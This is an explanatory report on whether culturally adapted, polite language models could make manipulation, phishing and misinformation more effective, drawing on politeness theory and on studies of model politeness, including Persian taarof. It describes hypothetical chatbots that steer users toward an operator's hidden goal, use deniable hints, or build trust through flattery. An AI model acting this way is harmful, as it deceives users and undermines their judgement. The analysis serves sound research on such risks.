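# Polite, culturally adapted language models and the risk of manipulation and misinformation

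## The warning and the terms it uses

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of text. English dominates those collections, and models tend to fall back on the fairly direct manners of English speakers when they write in other languages, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers are trying to correct this with culturally adapted models, which developers train or instruct to follow the manners of a particular language community. In *Comparing Styles across Languages*, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) offered one method, based on how native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese rate the politeness of written comments. They write in the paper's ethics statement that multilingual polite agents, models that choose their manners to suit the people they converse with, are important for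 teaching and therapy. They add that such agents could also serve "more effective manipulation or misinformation tactics".

That sentence is a warning that the study did not test. The researchers asked people how polite a comment sounded, but not whether they believed it or would act on it, and they built no agent that could have manipulated anybody. The warning is hedged with "could potentially" and comes without an example or a reference. Its place in the paper's ethics statement partly explains this. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) notes that ethics statements had only recently become mandatory at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language and computing. Authors use these statements to consider what others might do with their work, usually in a few lines and without new evidence. The warning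 may still be right, but testing it first requires defining its terms, several of which have more than one meaning in the literature.

### Face and the four politeness strategies

Much of the research on polite language models takes its vocabulary from Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, who studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in a Mayan region of Mexico, and British and American English. They argued that the same principles lie beneath very different customs. Their central idea is face, a person's public self-image. It has two parts: positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. ("Negative" carries no criticism here. It means only that the person wants others to refrain from something.)

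Everyday talk constantly threatens face. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it asks for time or effort that the hearer might prefer to keep. A criticism or disagreement threatens positive face, and an apology makes the speaker lose some face too. Brown and Levinson call such remarks face-threatening acts. People cannot avoid them for long, so they choose how to perform them. Someone who wants to borrow a neighbour's ladder, for example, can choose how to ask. The theory sorts these choices into four politeness strategies.

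| Strategy | What the speaker does | The request |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Asks directly | "Lend me your ladder." |
| Positive politeness | Shows liking for the hearer | "You always have the best tools on the street! Can we borrow your ladder?" |
| Negative politeness | Reduces the imposition | "I'm sorry to bother you, but could I possibly borrow your ladder?" |
| Off-record | Hints | "My gutters are full of leaves, and I can't reach them." |

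The right version depends on how much power the neighbour has over the speaker, how well the two know each other, and how large the favour is. Customs differ on all of these, so a choice that works in one country can fail in another. A poor choice matters even when the substance of the message is sound. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, point out that users may find a chatbot cold or insincere if it hedges where a person would have shown warmth. Avoiding such reactions is the ordinary, legitimate reason for wanting polite agents.

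The ladder also helps to separate tone, which is how a speaker words a message, from content, which is what the message claims or asks. The direct request and the apologetic one have the same content in different tones. The friendly version has almost the same content, but its compliment adds a small claim. The hint is a harder case because a neighbour could take it for small talk, and a speaker who is refused can deny having asked for anything. Gotzner and Mazzarella (2021), in *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, describe this deniability as part of the appeal of indirect speech, since the speaker leaves the interpreting to the hearer and so escapes some of the responsibility.

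Researchers who want to vary only tone face the same difficulty. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded remarks from a game of hidden identities using each of the four strategies. Two of the researchers then checked whether the meaning had survived. Both judged that it had for 12 of 13 remarks in the negative-politeness version, but for only 1 of 13 hints. The samples are tiny and one checker was much stricter than the other, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the gap is wide. An experiment that uses hints is therefore likely to change what people understand as well as how polite the remarks sound.

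### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that weaken a person's ability to decide well. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief, but manipulation can also work without falsehood, for instance by exploiting someone's emotions.

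El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. If the coach explains the proven health benefits, the client can weigh the evidence and say no. If the coach shames the client about their body, the pressure bypasses the client's judgement. The goal is the same in both cases and may well be good for the client, but only the shaming is manipulation. One coach can do both in a single session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

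Politeness does not determine whether a remark is honest persuasion or manipulation. The coach could list the health benefits in a bored monotone and still be persuading honestly. Telling the client that everyone at the gym has noticed their weight would still be shaming, even if the coach said it with tact and affection. So finding that a model is very polite does not show whether it is manipulative, or vice versa.

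Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative model output by its likely effect on the reader's decision, without requiring intent. This second approach is easier to apply to language models, since nobody can readily inspect a model's intentions, if it has any. Under it, manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the ability to reason, whether or not anyone intends it.

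Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. A model might constantly flatter and frighten its users without convincing any of them. Efficacy is also less specific to manipulation, because good arguments in the same conversation may have contributed to a change of mind. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their own measure "persuasive" efficacy rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

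### False information and dual use

Misinformation is usually distinguished from disinformation by intent. The United Nations' *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023) describes misinformation as inaccurate material shared in good faith, and disinformation as material spread to deceive and do harm. It also notes that no definition is universally accepted. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, uses "disinformation" for harmful falsehoods whatever the motive.

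Definitions that separate misinformation from disinformation by motive are hard to apply to language models. When a chatbot invents a court case or a drug dosage, nobody has shared anything in good or bad faith. Many psychologists use "misinformation" more broadly, for false information of any origin, which includes a chatbot's mistakes. Disinformation is then the subset that someone created to mislead. A chatbot's mistake can also originate as disinformation, since its sincere-sounding answer may repeat a lie that someone planted on a website.

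The last term, dual use, has the most varied history. European Union rules apply it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which leaves out most research on language. Kaffee and colleagues define it as the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent, and they expressly exclude unintended harm. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) uses an older, broader definition that includes the unintended consequences of research. A plain reading, under which a method has dual use if it serves beneficial and harmful ends, covers both definitions.

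Van Miltenburg put the question to researchers who work on text generation, and 23 replied. Their worries included texts designed to change behaviour, large-scale false news, and scams. One respondent found the question ridiculous and asked what harm one might do with matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. The objection is partly fair, because a telephone could also help a manipulator, so it is not very informative to say that a polite agent could. The warning is worth investigating only if cultural politeness makes some harm easier, more common or more effective than it would otherwise be.

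### Three routes to harm

Such harm could come about in three ways, which differ in who intends what.

An operator, the company or group that runs a chatbot service, can steer the chatbot towards a hidden goal through standing instructions that users normally do not see. Akbulut and colleagues built their experiments around such goals. Their model argued for one side in conversations about public policy, money or health. In one version, the instructions told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The second version illustrates that a chatbot can steer users without saying anything false. For example, a bank's chatbot might praise a customer's prudence in the way local custom prescribes while guiding every conversation towards the fund that earns the bank the most.

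A person can also use a model to write polite false messages and send them under any name. El-Sayed and colleagues include this case when they distinguish systems that talk to people directly from text that one person copies and uses on another. A clear example is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or an employer to obtain passwords or money. Three of van Miltenburg's respondents expected more scams or phishing. Cultural adaptation might help fraudsters a good deal. One who writes to pensioners in Japan without knowing the Japanese forms of respect may arouse suspicion with the greeting. An adapted model would supply the right greeting and express the fraudster's lie with a politeness and fluency that the fraudster lacks.

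Finally, an ordinary assistant's politeness can make its mistakes more believable, even when nobody intends harm. For example, a user might ask about a tax deadline and get the wrong date in a considerate reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites research in which people trusted machines more when the machines observed social etiquette. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness first among the features that help a model build trust and rapport, and they observe that trust makes people more open to both honest argument and manipulation. Trust presumably makes people more open to honest error as well. One of van Miltenburg's respondents was similarly concerned that human-like conversation might lead users to rely too heavily on what a system tells them.

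Honest mistakes by a polite model fall outside the narrow definition of dual use. Strictly speaking, they also fall outside the 2023 warning, since a "tactic" implies that someone has a purpose. They are still relevant here because the supposed mechanism is the same and doesn't require bad intent, so it could operate in any conversation where a polite assistant is wrong. A safeguard that detects malicious customers would not prevent this.

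### The four claims behind the warning

For the warning to come true, four claims must hold, and the report tests them in turn:

1. Models can produce the politeness that a given culture expects.
2. That politeness changes what people believe or do.
3. Someone uses it for harm.
4. Existing checks miss it.

The first claim is only about models, and researchers can examine it by asking native speakers to judge what a model writes. It is also the claim closest to the work Havaldar and colleagues did.

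The second is about people. "More effective" means that the same false or manipulative message has to work better in culturally fitting language than in blunt language or in foreign manners, so showing that a polite chatbot can persuade is not enough. A fair test therefore keeps the content the same. In practice, a courteous reply is often longer and may contain more checkable factual claims, a quantity known as information density. If courtesy and the number of claims increase together, there is no way to tell which of them changed the reader's mind.

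Evidence for the third claim has to come from outside the laboratory, from fraud cases, influence campaigns or the records of companies that run chatbots, because an experiment can show that a misuse is possible but not that anyone has carried it out. When an assistant is merely mistaken, there is no misuse to look for, and the claim becomes that assistants give polite but wrong answers on matters where people act on the answer.

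The fourth claim covers several defences. Developers train models to refuse some requests, companies monitor how customers use their services, and platforms filter what people post. The last defence is the reader's own suspicion, which clumsy or rude wording may sometimes raise and politeness may lower. A check that looks for insults and threats is likely to miss a polite lie, but one that compares statements with the facts should work equally well whatever the tone.

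## Theory: why politeness might help a deceiver, and why it might not

Theory can suggest how politeness might help a deceiver and when it should not, but it cannot show that a polite falsehood works better than a blunt one. Most of the relevant theory concerns how speakers choose their words, so its implications for what hearers believe have to be inferred.

### The weight of a request

Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers judge how serious a face-threatening act is by adding up three things:

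W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as that culture ranks it. As the weight grows, speakers should move from the direct strategy to positive politeness, then to negative politeness, and finally to hints. If the weight is too great, they may say nothing.

The formula has no fixed cut-offs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5, and speakers are direct up to a weight of 4, use positive politeness from 5 to 7, negative politeness from 8 to 10, and hint from 11 upwards. A cousin and a stranger each want the same person, who is some years older than both, to pass on an article that nobody has checked. In culture A, age brings no authority and passing on an article is a small favour. In culture B, age brings authority,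 and anyone who passes on an article vouches for it with their own name.

| Culture | Who asks | D | P | R | W | Expected request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cousin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | "Share this." |
| A | Stranger | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly share this?" |
| B | Cousin | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly share this?" |
| B | Stranger | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | "More people ought to know about this." |

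A chatbot with the manners of culture A would be too direct in culture B, whoever it claimed to be, and cultural adaptation would correct that. But the formula has no term for truth, so the weight of the request would be the same whether the article was accurate or invented. The formula can therefore help a deceiver phrase the request with suitable politeness, but it does not predict that anyone will believe the article.

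It also only partly predicts speakers' choices. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, asked 114 people how a new employee would ask a colleague for help with a statistical analysis. They varied whether the colleague was a supervisor or another newcomer, whether the colleague was a former roommate or a near stranger, and whether the help would take 15 minutes or three hours. Greater power and distance made the deferential request more popular and the blunt one less so, as the formula predicts, but the size of the favour had no significant effect on either. Participants never made the final move to hints, even when all three factors were high, and the deferential request was the favourite in all eight versions. The stranger's hint in culture B is therefore the most doubtful entry in the table above.

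Some critics reject the whole approach. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that Brown and Levinson described the softening of face-threatening acts in general, which is not the same as politeness. They think analysts should not predict what counts as polite, because people work that out as they interact. The formula also does not cover some customs, such as the use of honorifics in Japanese even when nobody's face is at risk.

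### Polite speech as a trade-off

A newer approach treats politeness as a compromise between goals. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, imagine that Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann wants to inform him, to be kind to him and to appear well in his eyes. The usefulness of any remark to Ann is:

U(total) = ω(inf) × U(inf) + ω(soc) × U(soc) + ω(pres) × U(pres) − C

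Each ω is a weight for how much Ann cares about that goal. U(inf), the informational part, is the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the truth after hearing the remark. U(soc), the kindness part, is the rating that the remark leads Bob to expect, on a scale from zero to three hearts. U(pres), the self-presentational part, is the logarithm of the probability Bob gives to Ann having the motives she wants to display, such as a mixture of honesty and kindness. C is a small penalty for longer remarks. Ann is most likely to choose the remark with the highest total, but she sometimes chooses another.

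Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts and Ann's weights are 0.4 for informing, 0.1 for kindness and 0.5 for appearing both honest and kind. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Remark | Probability Bob gives to the truth | Hearts Bob expects | Probability Ann seems honest and kind | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.22 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.10 |
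| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.2 | −1.06 |

The total in the last row is 0.4 × ln 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.5 × ln 0.50 − 0.2, or about −1.06. The vague remark has the highest total because it is the only one that makes Ann look both honest and kind.

Suppose Ann is a deceiver who wants only to seem honest and kind, and doesn't care whether Bob learns anything or feels better. With all the weight on appearance, "It wasn't terrible" scores −0.89 and each of the other remarks scores −2.30. The deceiver therefore picks the same words as the sincere Ann, and Bob can't tell from the remark alone which one he is talking to. Yoon and colleagues did not study deceivers, but their equation can describe them.

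The same equation gives a deceiver a reason to be rude. A speaker who wants to seem honest, and doesn't mind seeming unkind, should say "It was terrible", because Bob cannot attribute that remark to kindness. Yoon and colleagues note that someone who wants to appear informative should speak more negatively than someone who really is informative. A fraudster whose main difficulty is being believed might therefore do better to be blunt than tactful.

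To test the equation, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the poem was bad and Ann wanted both, participants more often chose phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The equation accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices. A version without the kindness goal accounted for 96%, so the 97% alone is little evidence for including that goal, but a stricter comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full equation by a factor of at least 50,000. Participants only predicted Ann's words, and the study didn't measure what a listener in Bob's position would believe. Yoon and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in the weights, in how much listeners value praise and in how much niceness listeners expect, but they had no data from other countries.

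In this account Ann knows the truth and chooses words that blur it. *How to handle the truth* (Carcassi and Franke, 2023) describes politeness as strategic truth-stretching, in which the speaker also chooses what content to convey, trying to be both kind and truthful enough. If Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts, she might decide to convey one heart and then choose words to fit. If this account is right, politeness can affect content as well as tone. A considerate assistant could then mislead people without any deceiver behind it, for example by calling a failing business plan "promising". Experiments that hold the content fixed would not detect this.

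### Politeness, flattery and mimicry

None of this yet explains why hearers would be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues, who also propose safeguards, sort the ways in which AI systems persuade into six mechanisms:

- trust and rapport
- anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human traits to a machine
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, such as threats and scapegoating
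- changes to how choices are presented, such as default options

They classify politeness, flattery and mimicry under trust and rapport, not under manipulative strategies. In their view, building rapport still carries some risk even when nobody exploits it, because an AI system that behaves like a friend may give the illusion of having feelings.

Flattery, mimicry and politeness differ in how close they come to deceit. Flattery is insincere praise, so it contains a false claim or at least a false show of opinion. Mimicry copies a person's emotions or behaviour. A system can be polite without doing either. The research that El-Sayed and colleagues cite is more about whether people like a system than whether they believe it: people respond more favourably to polite systems, enjoy interactions with systems that mimic them, and under some conditions think better of an interaction after flattery.

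El-Sayed and colleagues' list has no separate entry for cultural adaptation. The closest is personalisation, which includes adjusting a model's tone to a user's preferences. They see little inherent harm in personalisation but warn that it can make manipulation more effective. They also argue that giving sound reasons is not rational persuasion if the audience cannot understand the language or register. Honest persuasion therefore also requires some adaptation.

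### Less resistance to being pushed

A blunt instruction threatens the hearer's wish not to be imposed on, and people may resist it for that reason alone. Negative politeness reduces that threat. "You may wish to consider moving your savings" at least appears to leave the decision with the customer, while "Move your savings now" could prompt the customer to question the speaker's right to give orders. If the advice is bad, a customer who would have rejected the blunt version might follow the polite one. Experiments on forceful wording test this directly.

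But politeness can also make refusal easier. *Being polite is a handicap* (van Rooy, 2003) compares "Take me home!" with "Could you possibly take me home?" and notes that politeness seems to increase with the hearer's freedom to opt out. A courteous manipulator may meet less resistance but also make it more comfortable to say no. Theory does not determine which effect is larger. The argument is also weaker for plain statements of fact, since someone who gives a wrong tax deadline isn't obviously pressuring anyone.

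### Trust, and the problem of cheap courtesy

People are more inclined to agree to requests from someone they like, so politeness may help a deceiver by making the deceiver likeable. The main objection is that liars can be polite without effort. If they can be as polite as honest speakers, a sensible listener should not treat politeness as evidence of honesty.

Van Rooy models this as a game. Someone asks for a favour and is either grateful, in which case they will return it, or ungrateful. The hearer cannot tell which, but knows that only a quarter of people are grateful. Helping a grateful person is worth 2 to the hearer, helping an ungrateful one is worth 0, and refusing is worth 1. Either kind of asker gains 1 from getting help.

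If politeness has no downside for the speaker, everybody is polite. Helping is then worth an average of ¼ × 2 = 0.5 to the hearer, which is less than 1, so the hearer refuses. But suppose that a polite request lowers a grateful person's payoff by 0.5 and an ungrateful person's by 1.5. Grateful people still gain 0.5 overall from asking politely, while ungrateful people would lose 0.5. Only grateful people then ask politely, so the hearer can tell who is worth helping. In van Rooy's account, the reduction in payoff comes from the social debt that a polite request creates, or from the status that the speaker gives up.

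A chatbot has no status to lose and cannot owe anyone a favour, so by this reasoning people should ignore its manners, but they may not. Van Rooy admits that the mechanism is imperfect and that "slimy fellows can survive". In *Argumentation with (bounded) rational agents*, van Rooy (by then spelled van Rooij) and de Jaegher point out that the standard theory predicts that hearers will see through every attempt at manipulation, although such attempts are not unusual. They ask which of its assumptions must be dropped. One obvious candidate is the assumption that hearers are perfectly rational. People who have learned to trust polite humans may trust polite machines out of habit.

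The game also suggests how cultural adaptation in particular could do damage. A foreign fraudster once needed years of study, or a local accomplice, to write a respectful letter in Japanese. Because good local manners were hard for outsiders to learn, they were some evidence that the writer belonged to the community. If a language model reduces the dishonest writer's cost of being polite from 1.5 to below 1, dishonest writers will start being polite too, and good manners will stop being evidence. Readers who still rely on them will be easier to deceive until they learn not to. Honest strangers would also lose, since their manners would no longer earn them trust. This argument goes beyond van Rooy's analysis, which concerns social debts and not language skills, but it is perhaps the best theoretical reason to single out culturally adapted models.

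### Deniability

Hints let a speaker convey something without being held to it. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives the example of a driver who considers bribing a police officer but does not know whether the officer is honest. If the driver only hints at a bribe, a corrupt officer will understand and take the money, while an honest one may also understand but lack the proof for an arrest.

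Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all officers are honest, a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $2,000. A driver who says nothing always pays $200. An open bribe costs 0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $50 = $1,025 on average. A veiled bribe costs 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $50 = $125 on average, so it is the best choice. This result depends on honest officers needing more certainty to act than corrupt ones do. If both kinds react to the same wording in the same way, hinting is never the best choice in the basic model.

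A deceptive chatbot could exploit a similar gap. It might remark that "a lot of parents have been asking questions about that clinic", and leave worried readers to imagine a scandal. A sceptical reader who complained would have no false statement to point to. However, *Communication and deniability* notes that some denials are more credible than others, and deniability is most useful to speakers with something to lose. A company that runs a chatbot under its own name has a reputation to protect and may face lawsuits, so it needs deniability much more than a fraudster with a throwaway account does.

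Hints also carry less information. Pinker and colleagues call indirect speech inefficient and vulnerable to misunderstanding, and few of the hints in Li and colleagues' rewording test kept their original meaning. A deceiver who needs a victim to type a password into a particular page has to make that request clear.

Deniability may not have much to do with politeness. In Lee and Pinker's study, between 21% and 34% of participants chose a hint when the employee needed a favour, compared with 58% when the speaker was offering a bribe, 86% when threatening a student and 91% when proposing sex. People hinted when they were unsure whether the hearer would be willing or hostile, even where the three factors in Brown and Levinson's formula were no higher than in the most demanding favour. Earlier studies that Lee and Pinker cite found that people often judge hints less polite than deference. For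 example, "Didn't I already ask you to empty the dishwasher?" is indirect but rude. Yoon and colleagues also doubt that deniability is needed to explain most politeness, since people are polite to friends they have no conflict with. But they think it matters more when interests diverge, as they do between a deceiver and a victim.

### Misread hedges

Polite speakers soften bad news, and hearers then have to guess how much they softened it. If a doctor says "It might be worth having that looked at", the patient may think the risk is small, that it is large but expressed gently, or that the check is just routine. Yoon and colleagues cite *The risk of polite misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011) on the danger of such misunderstandings when the stakes are high. If a chatbot responds to a dangerous belief about drug doses with "that may not be entirely accurate", the user could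 go on believing it.

Hearers do make some allowance for tact. "Some guests disliked your speech" would ordinarily suggest that others did not. *Politeness, Relevance and Scalar Inferences* (Mazzarella, 2015) discusses research showing that people are less likely to draw this "not all" conclusion when the remark threatens someone's face. They allow that the truth may be worse than the wording suggests. Hearers can still be falsely reassured if they allow too little for tact, or needlessly alarmed if they allow too much.

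This mechanism explains honest mistakes and clumsy kindness better than deliberate deception, because a liar usually wants the false claim to sound certain. It may even be a reason for cultural adaptation. If countries differ in how much they soften bad news, readers should interpret a hedge more accurately when it follows local custom than when it is translated from English.

### Courtesy in the wrong place

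Politeness can also put people on guard. In interviews for *Should robots be polite?*, 14 participants described people using politeness to achieve something, and one spoke of wanting to "draw a benefit from it". In Lee and Pinker's study, the friendly request, which addressed the colleague as a fellow workaholic, was surprisingly unpopular. Lee and Pinker suggest that it may have seemed manipulative or presumptuous because it assumed closeness.

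Brown and Levinson's formula offers one explanation, because a hearer can use it in reverse, to infer the weight of a request from its politeness. If a cousin in culture A begins with an elaborate apology, the weight must be higher than it appears. The favour may be larger than the cousin admits, or the writer may not be the cousin.

This objection is strongest against models that misjudge politeness. A well-adapted model would avoid the misplaced apology and the suspicion it causes, which supports the warning. But a model can know a culture and still misjudge how polite to be, because social distance (D) and power (P) depend on the particular relationship. It is far from clear how socially distant a pensioner is from a bank's chatbot, or which of them has the power. If Locher and Watts are right that people settle such things as they interact, training a model on a country's general customs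 will only partly teach it how to be polite there.

### What experiments would have to measure

If cultural fit helps deceivers, local manners should work better than equally polite foreign ones, not just better than rudeness, since any kind of courtesy might do that. The advantage should be larger for requests than for bare factual claims, because the formula deals with impositions. It should shrink when readers know they are talking to a machine with something to sell, provided they reason as van Rooy's hearers do. Hints should be easier for the speaker to deny, but more readers should fail to understand them.

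Theory does not predict how large any of these effects are. Where two mechanisms have opposite effects, it also does not predict whether politeness helps or hinders a deceiver overall. Researchers would have to re-estimate the weights in Yoon and colleagues' equation for other countries, and they would need separate evidence on what hearers believe after a polite falsehood and whether they act on it.

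## Tests of models: can they produce the politeness a culture expects?

A model can use local manners to mislead people only if it can produce them, and in 2023 there was good reason to doubt that models could. Havaldar and colleagues noted that multilingual models of the time were better at recognising a style than at writing in it. They therefore trained models to predict how polite native speakers would find a comment, and then worked out which words the predictions depended on.

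### How Havaldar and colleagues measured politeness

The researchers collected 22,800 comments, 5,700 each in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, from Wikipedia talk pages, where volunteer editors discuss changes to articles. They used only articles that exist in all four languages so that the topics would be similar. Three native speakers rated each comment as rude, slightly rude, neutral, slightly polite or polite. The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged them.

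The raters often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.186 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The statistic understates how closely they agreed, because it counts "polite" against "slightly polite" as a full disagreement. An older collection of English comments scored only 0.153 when Havaldar and colleagues converted it to a five-point scale. Still, the low agreement means that a language community has no single standard of politeness for a model to learn, so a model can at best match the average rater.

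Next, the researchers needed lists of words that play the same role in each language. Lists already existed for English and Chinese, with categories such as gratitude, apology and hedging. The researchers machine-translated the English lists into Spanish and the Chinese lists into Japanese. One word often has several counterparts, so they added words of similar meaning. "Sorry", for example, became "lo siento", "perdón" and "perdona". They then removed rare words and any word whose link with politeness did not match the rest of its category, such as the Spanish "señala" ("points out") among the hedges. In Japanese, 90% of comments contained at least one word from the finished lists, compared with 57% for the machine-translated lists alone.

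The researchers also trained one model per language to predict the ratings. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.65, so they account for roughly 42% of the variation. To find out what each word contributed, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the pieces of text that a model reads, and the result is the predicted politeness score. The Shapley value of a piece is the average change in the prediction when that piece joins different combinations of the others. A word may consist of several pieces, so the researchers first added up the values within each word:

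Imp(w) = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v₁ to v_K are the values of the K pieces of word w. They then averaged over every appearance of a word from category C:

Imp(C) = (1/N) × Σ Imp(w)

N is the number of times words from the category appear in the dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model splits "apologies" into two pieces with values of 0.3 and 0.2, so the word's importance is 0.5. If three other apologetic words in the dataset have importances of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 (perhaps a sarcastic "sorry"), the category's importance is 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.3. An apologetic word therefore raises the predicted rating by 0.3 on average, a little under a third of the distance from "neutral" to "slightly polite". The researchers did the same for types of sentence, such as questions and statements of opinion.

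### What differed between the languages

Thanks and apologies were polite in all four languages, but other habits did not translate.

| Feature | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" | Not a sign of politeness | Not a sign of politeness | Strongly polite | Not a sign of politeness |
| Yes/no questions | Polite | Mildly rude | Mildly rude | Rude |
| Indirect openers ("by the way") | Polite | Rude | Polite | Rude |
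| Deferential words ("good", "interesting") | Polite | Polite | Polite | Slightly rude |

Familiar terms such as "bro" and "mate" were rude in English and Chinese but polite in Japanese. The researchers suggest that English and Chinese speakers may find such terms too familiar, or that they often use them sarcastically.

The result for "please" is less strange given that editors on talk pages often attach the word to a reproach, as in "This has been debated to death; please read the archives". The same editor might say "please" to a waiter without implying any reproach. The importance score therefore reflects how Wikipedia editors use a word as well as what it means to native speakers. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly resemble workplace communication, and that Spain and Mexico probably differ although they share a language. Two further checks, one with a larger model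 and one with models trained on only one language, mostly matched on which features were polite or rude but differed on how strongly.

These findings give developers a reason not to translate polite English phrases word for word. A Chinese chatbot that asks "Is it necessary to add so many pictures?" may cause more offence than an English one asking the same question. But the study only measured politeness and had no model write replies, so it cannot show that a model would avoid that question.

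### Models' own manners in English

Zhao and Hawkins had models write replies in English, the language that models know best, using Yoon and colleagues' scenarios about judging someone's poem or presentation. In the first experiment, models chose among eight fixed answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". Model size mattered a good deal. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with people's choices at 0.75, and those of the small Llama 3.1 8B at only 0.11. Like people, one of the better models preferred "It wasn't terrible" when it had to be both kind and informative about a bad performance.

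In the second experiment, 156 people in the United States and Britain wrote their own replies, as did three large models. As people's opinion of the work rose, they hedged less and praised it more warmly. The models also praised more, but they kept hedging and using other forms of negative politeness. For example, when the poem had earned two hearts out of three and the speaker wanted to be informative, one person wrote that it had merit and was "pretty good". A model wrote that it liked most of the poem but that there was "definitely room for improvement in a few places". Readers who expect hedging only with bad news may take such a reply as more critical than it is.

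The exact size of this difference is uncertain because sorting replies into politeness strategies is partly subjective. Zhao and Hawkins first had two language models label the replies, and the models assigned identical sets of labels only 39.8% of the time. The researchers then checked and corrected the labels by hand, but they admit that others might label many cases differently.

Another 156 people compared the human and model replies, and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. So models can depart from local habits and still please local readers. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain the preference. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their politeness strategies, and the researchers suspect that evaluators picked whichever reply sounded nicer. A simple computer program could tell human from model replies with about 83% accuracy, but the researchers did not test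 whether people could. If people can, a model's polite style would do little to disguise a fraudster posing as a neighbour, even if readers like it.

The three models date from 2024, so these results describe how an earlier generation behaved. The experiment also covered only English, where a model that defaults to English manners is least likely to go wrong.

### Ritual courtesy in Persian

A harder case is taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time". A foreigner might accept, but an Iranian would normally recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

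Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 short role-plays of this kind, with a language model helping on some variations, and native speakers reviewed them. Persian custom calls for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios, and in the rest it would be out of place. Five models replied to the scenarios in English, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the written expectation. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments 94% of the time. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people.

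| Who replied | Correct when custom calls for taarof | Correct when taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

When taarof was expected, the models fell 40 to 48 percentage points short of native speakers and did about as well as non-Iranians. They were rarely rude. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of one model's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations. The models typically failed by accepting an offer at once or by thanking someone for a compliment instead of playing it down, both of which are polite in English.

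The language of the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Much of the knowledge was evidently already in the models, but English prompts did not elicit it. A fraudster or company targeting Iranians would normally write in Persian, so the English scores understate what these models could do where misuse is most likely.

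Training closed most of the remaining gap for one small model, Llama 3 8B. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 37.2% to 57.6%. The researchers then trained it on 532 examples with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Its score reached 79.5%, or 62 of the 78 test scenarios in which taarof was expected. That is close to the native speakers' 81.8%, and it took only a few hundred examples and a model that anyone can download. Gohari Sadr and colleagues mention that such techniques could help people build systems that "manipulate through cultural mimicry".

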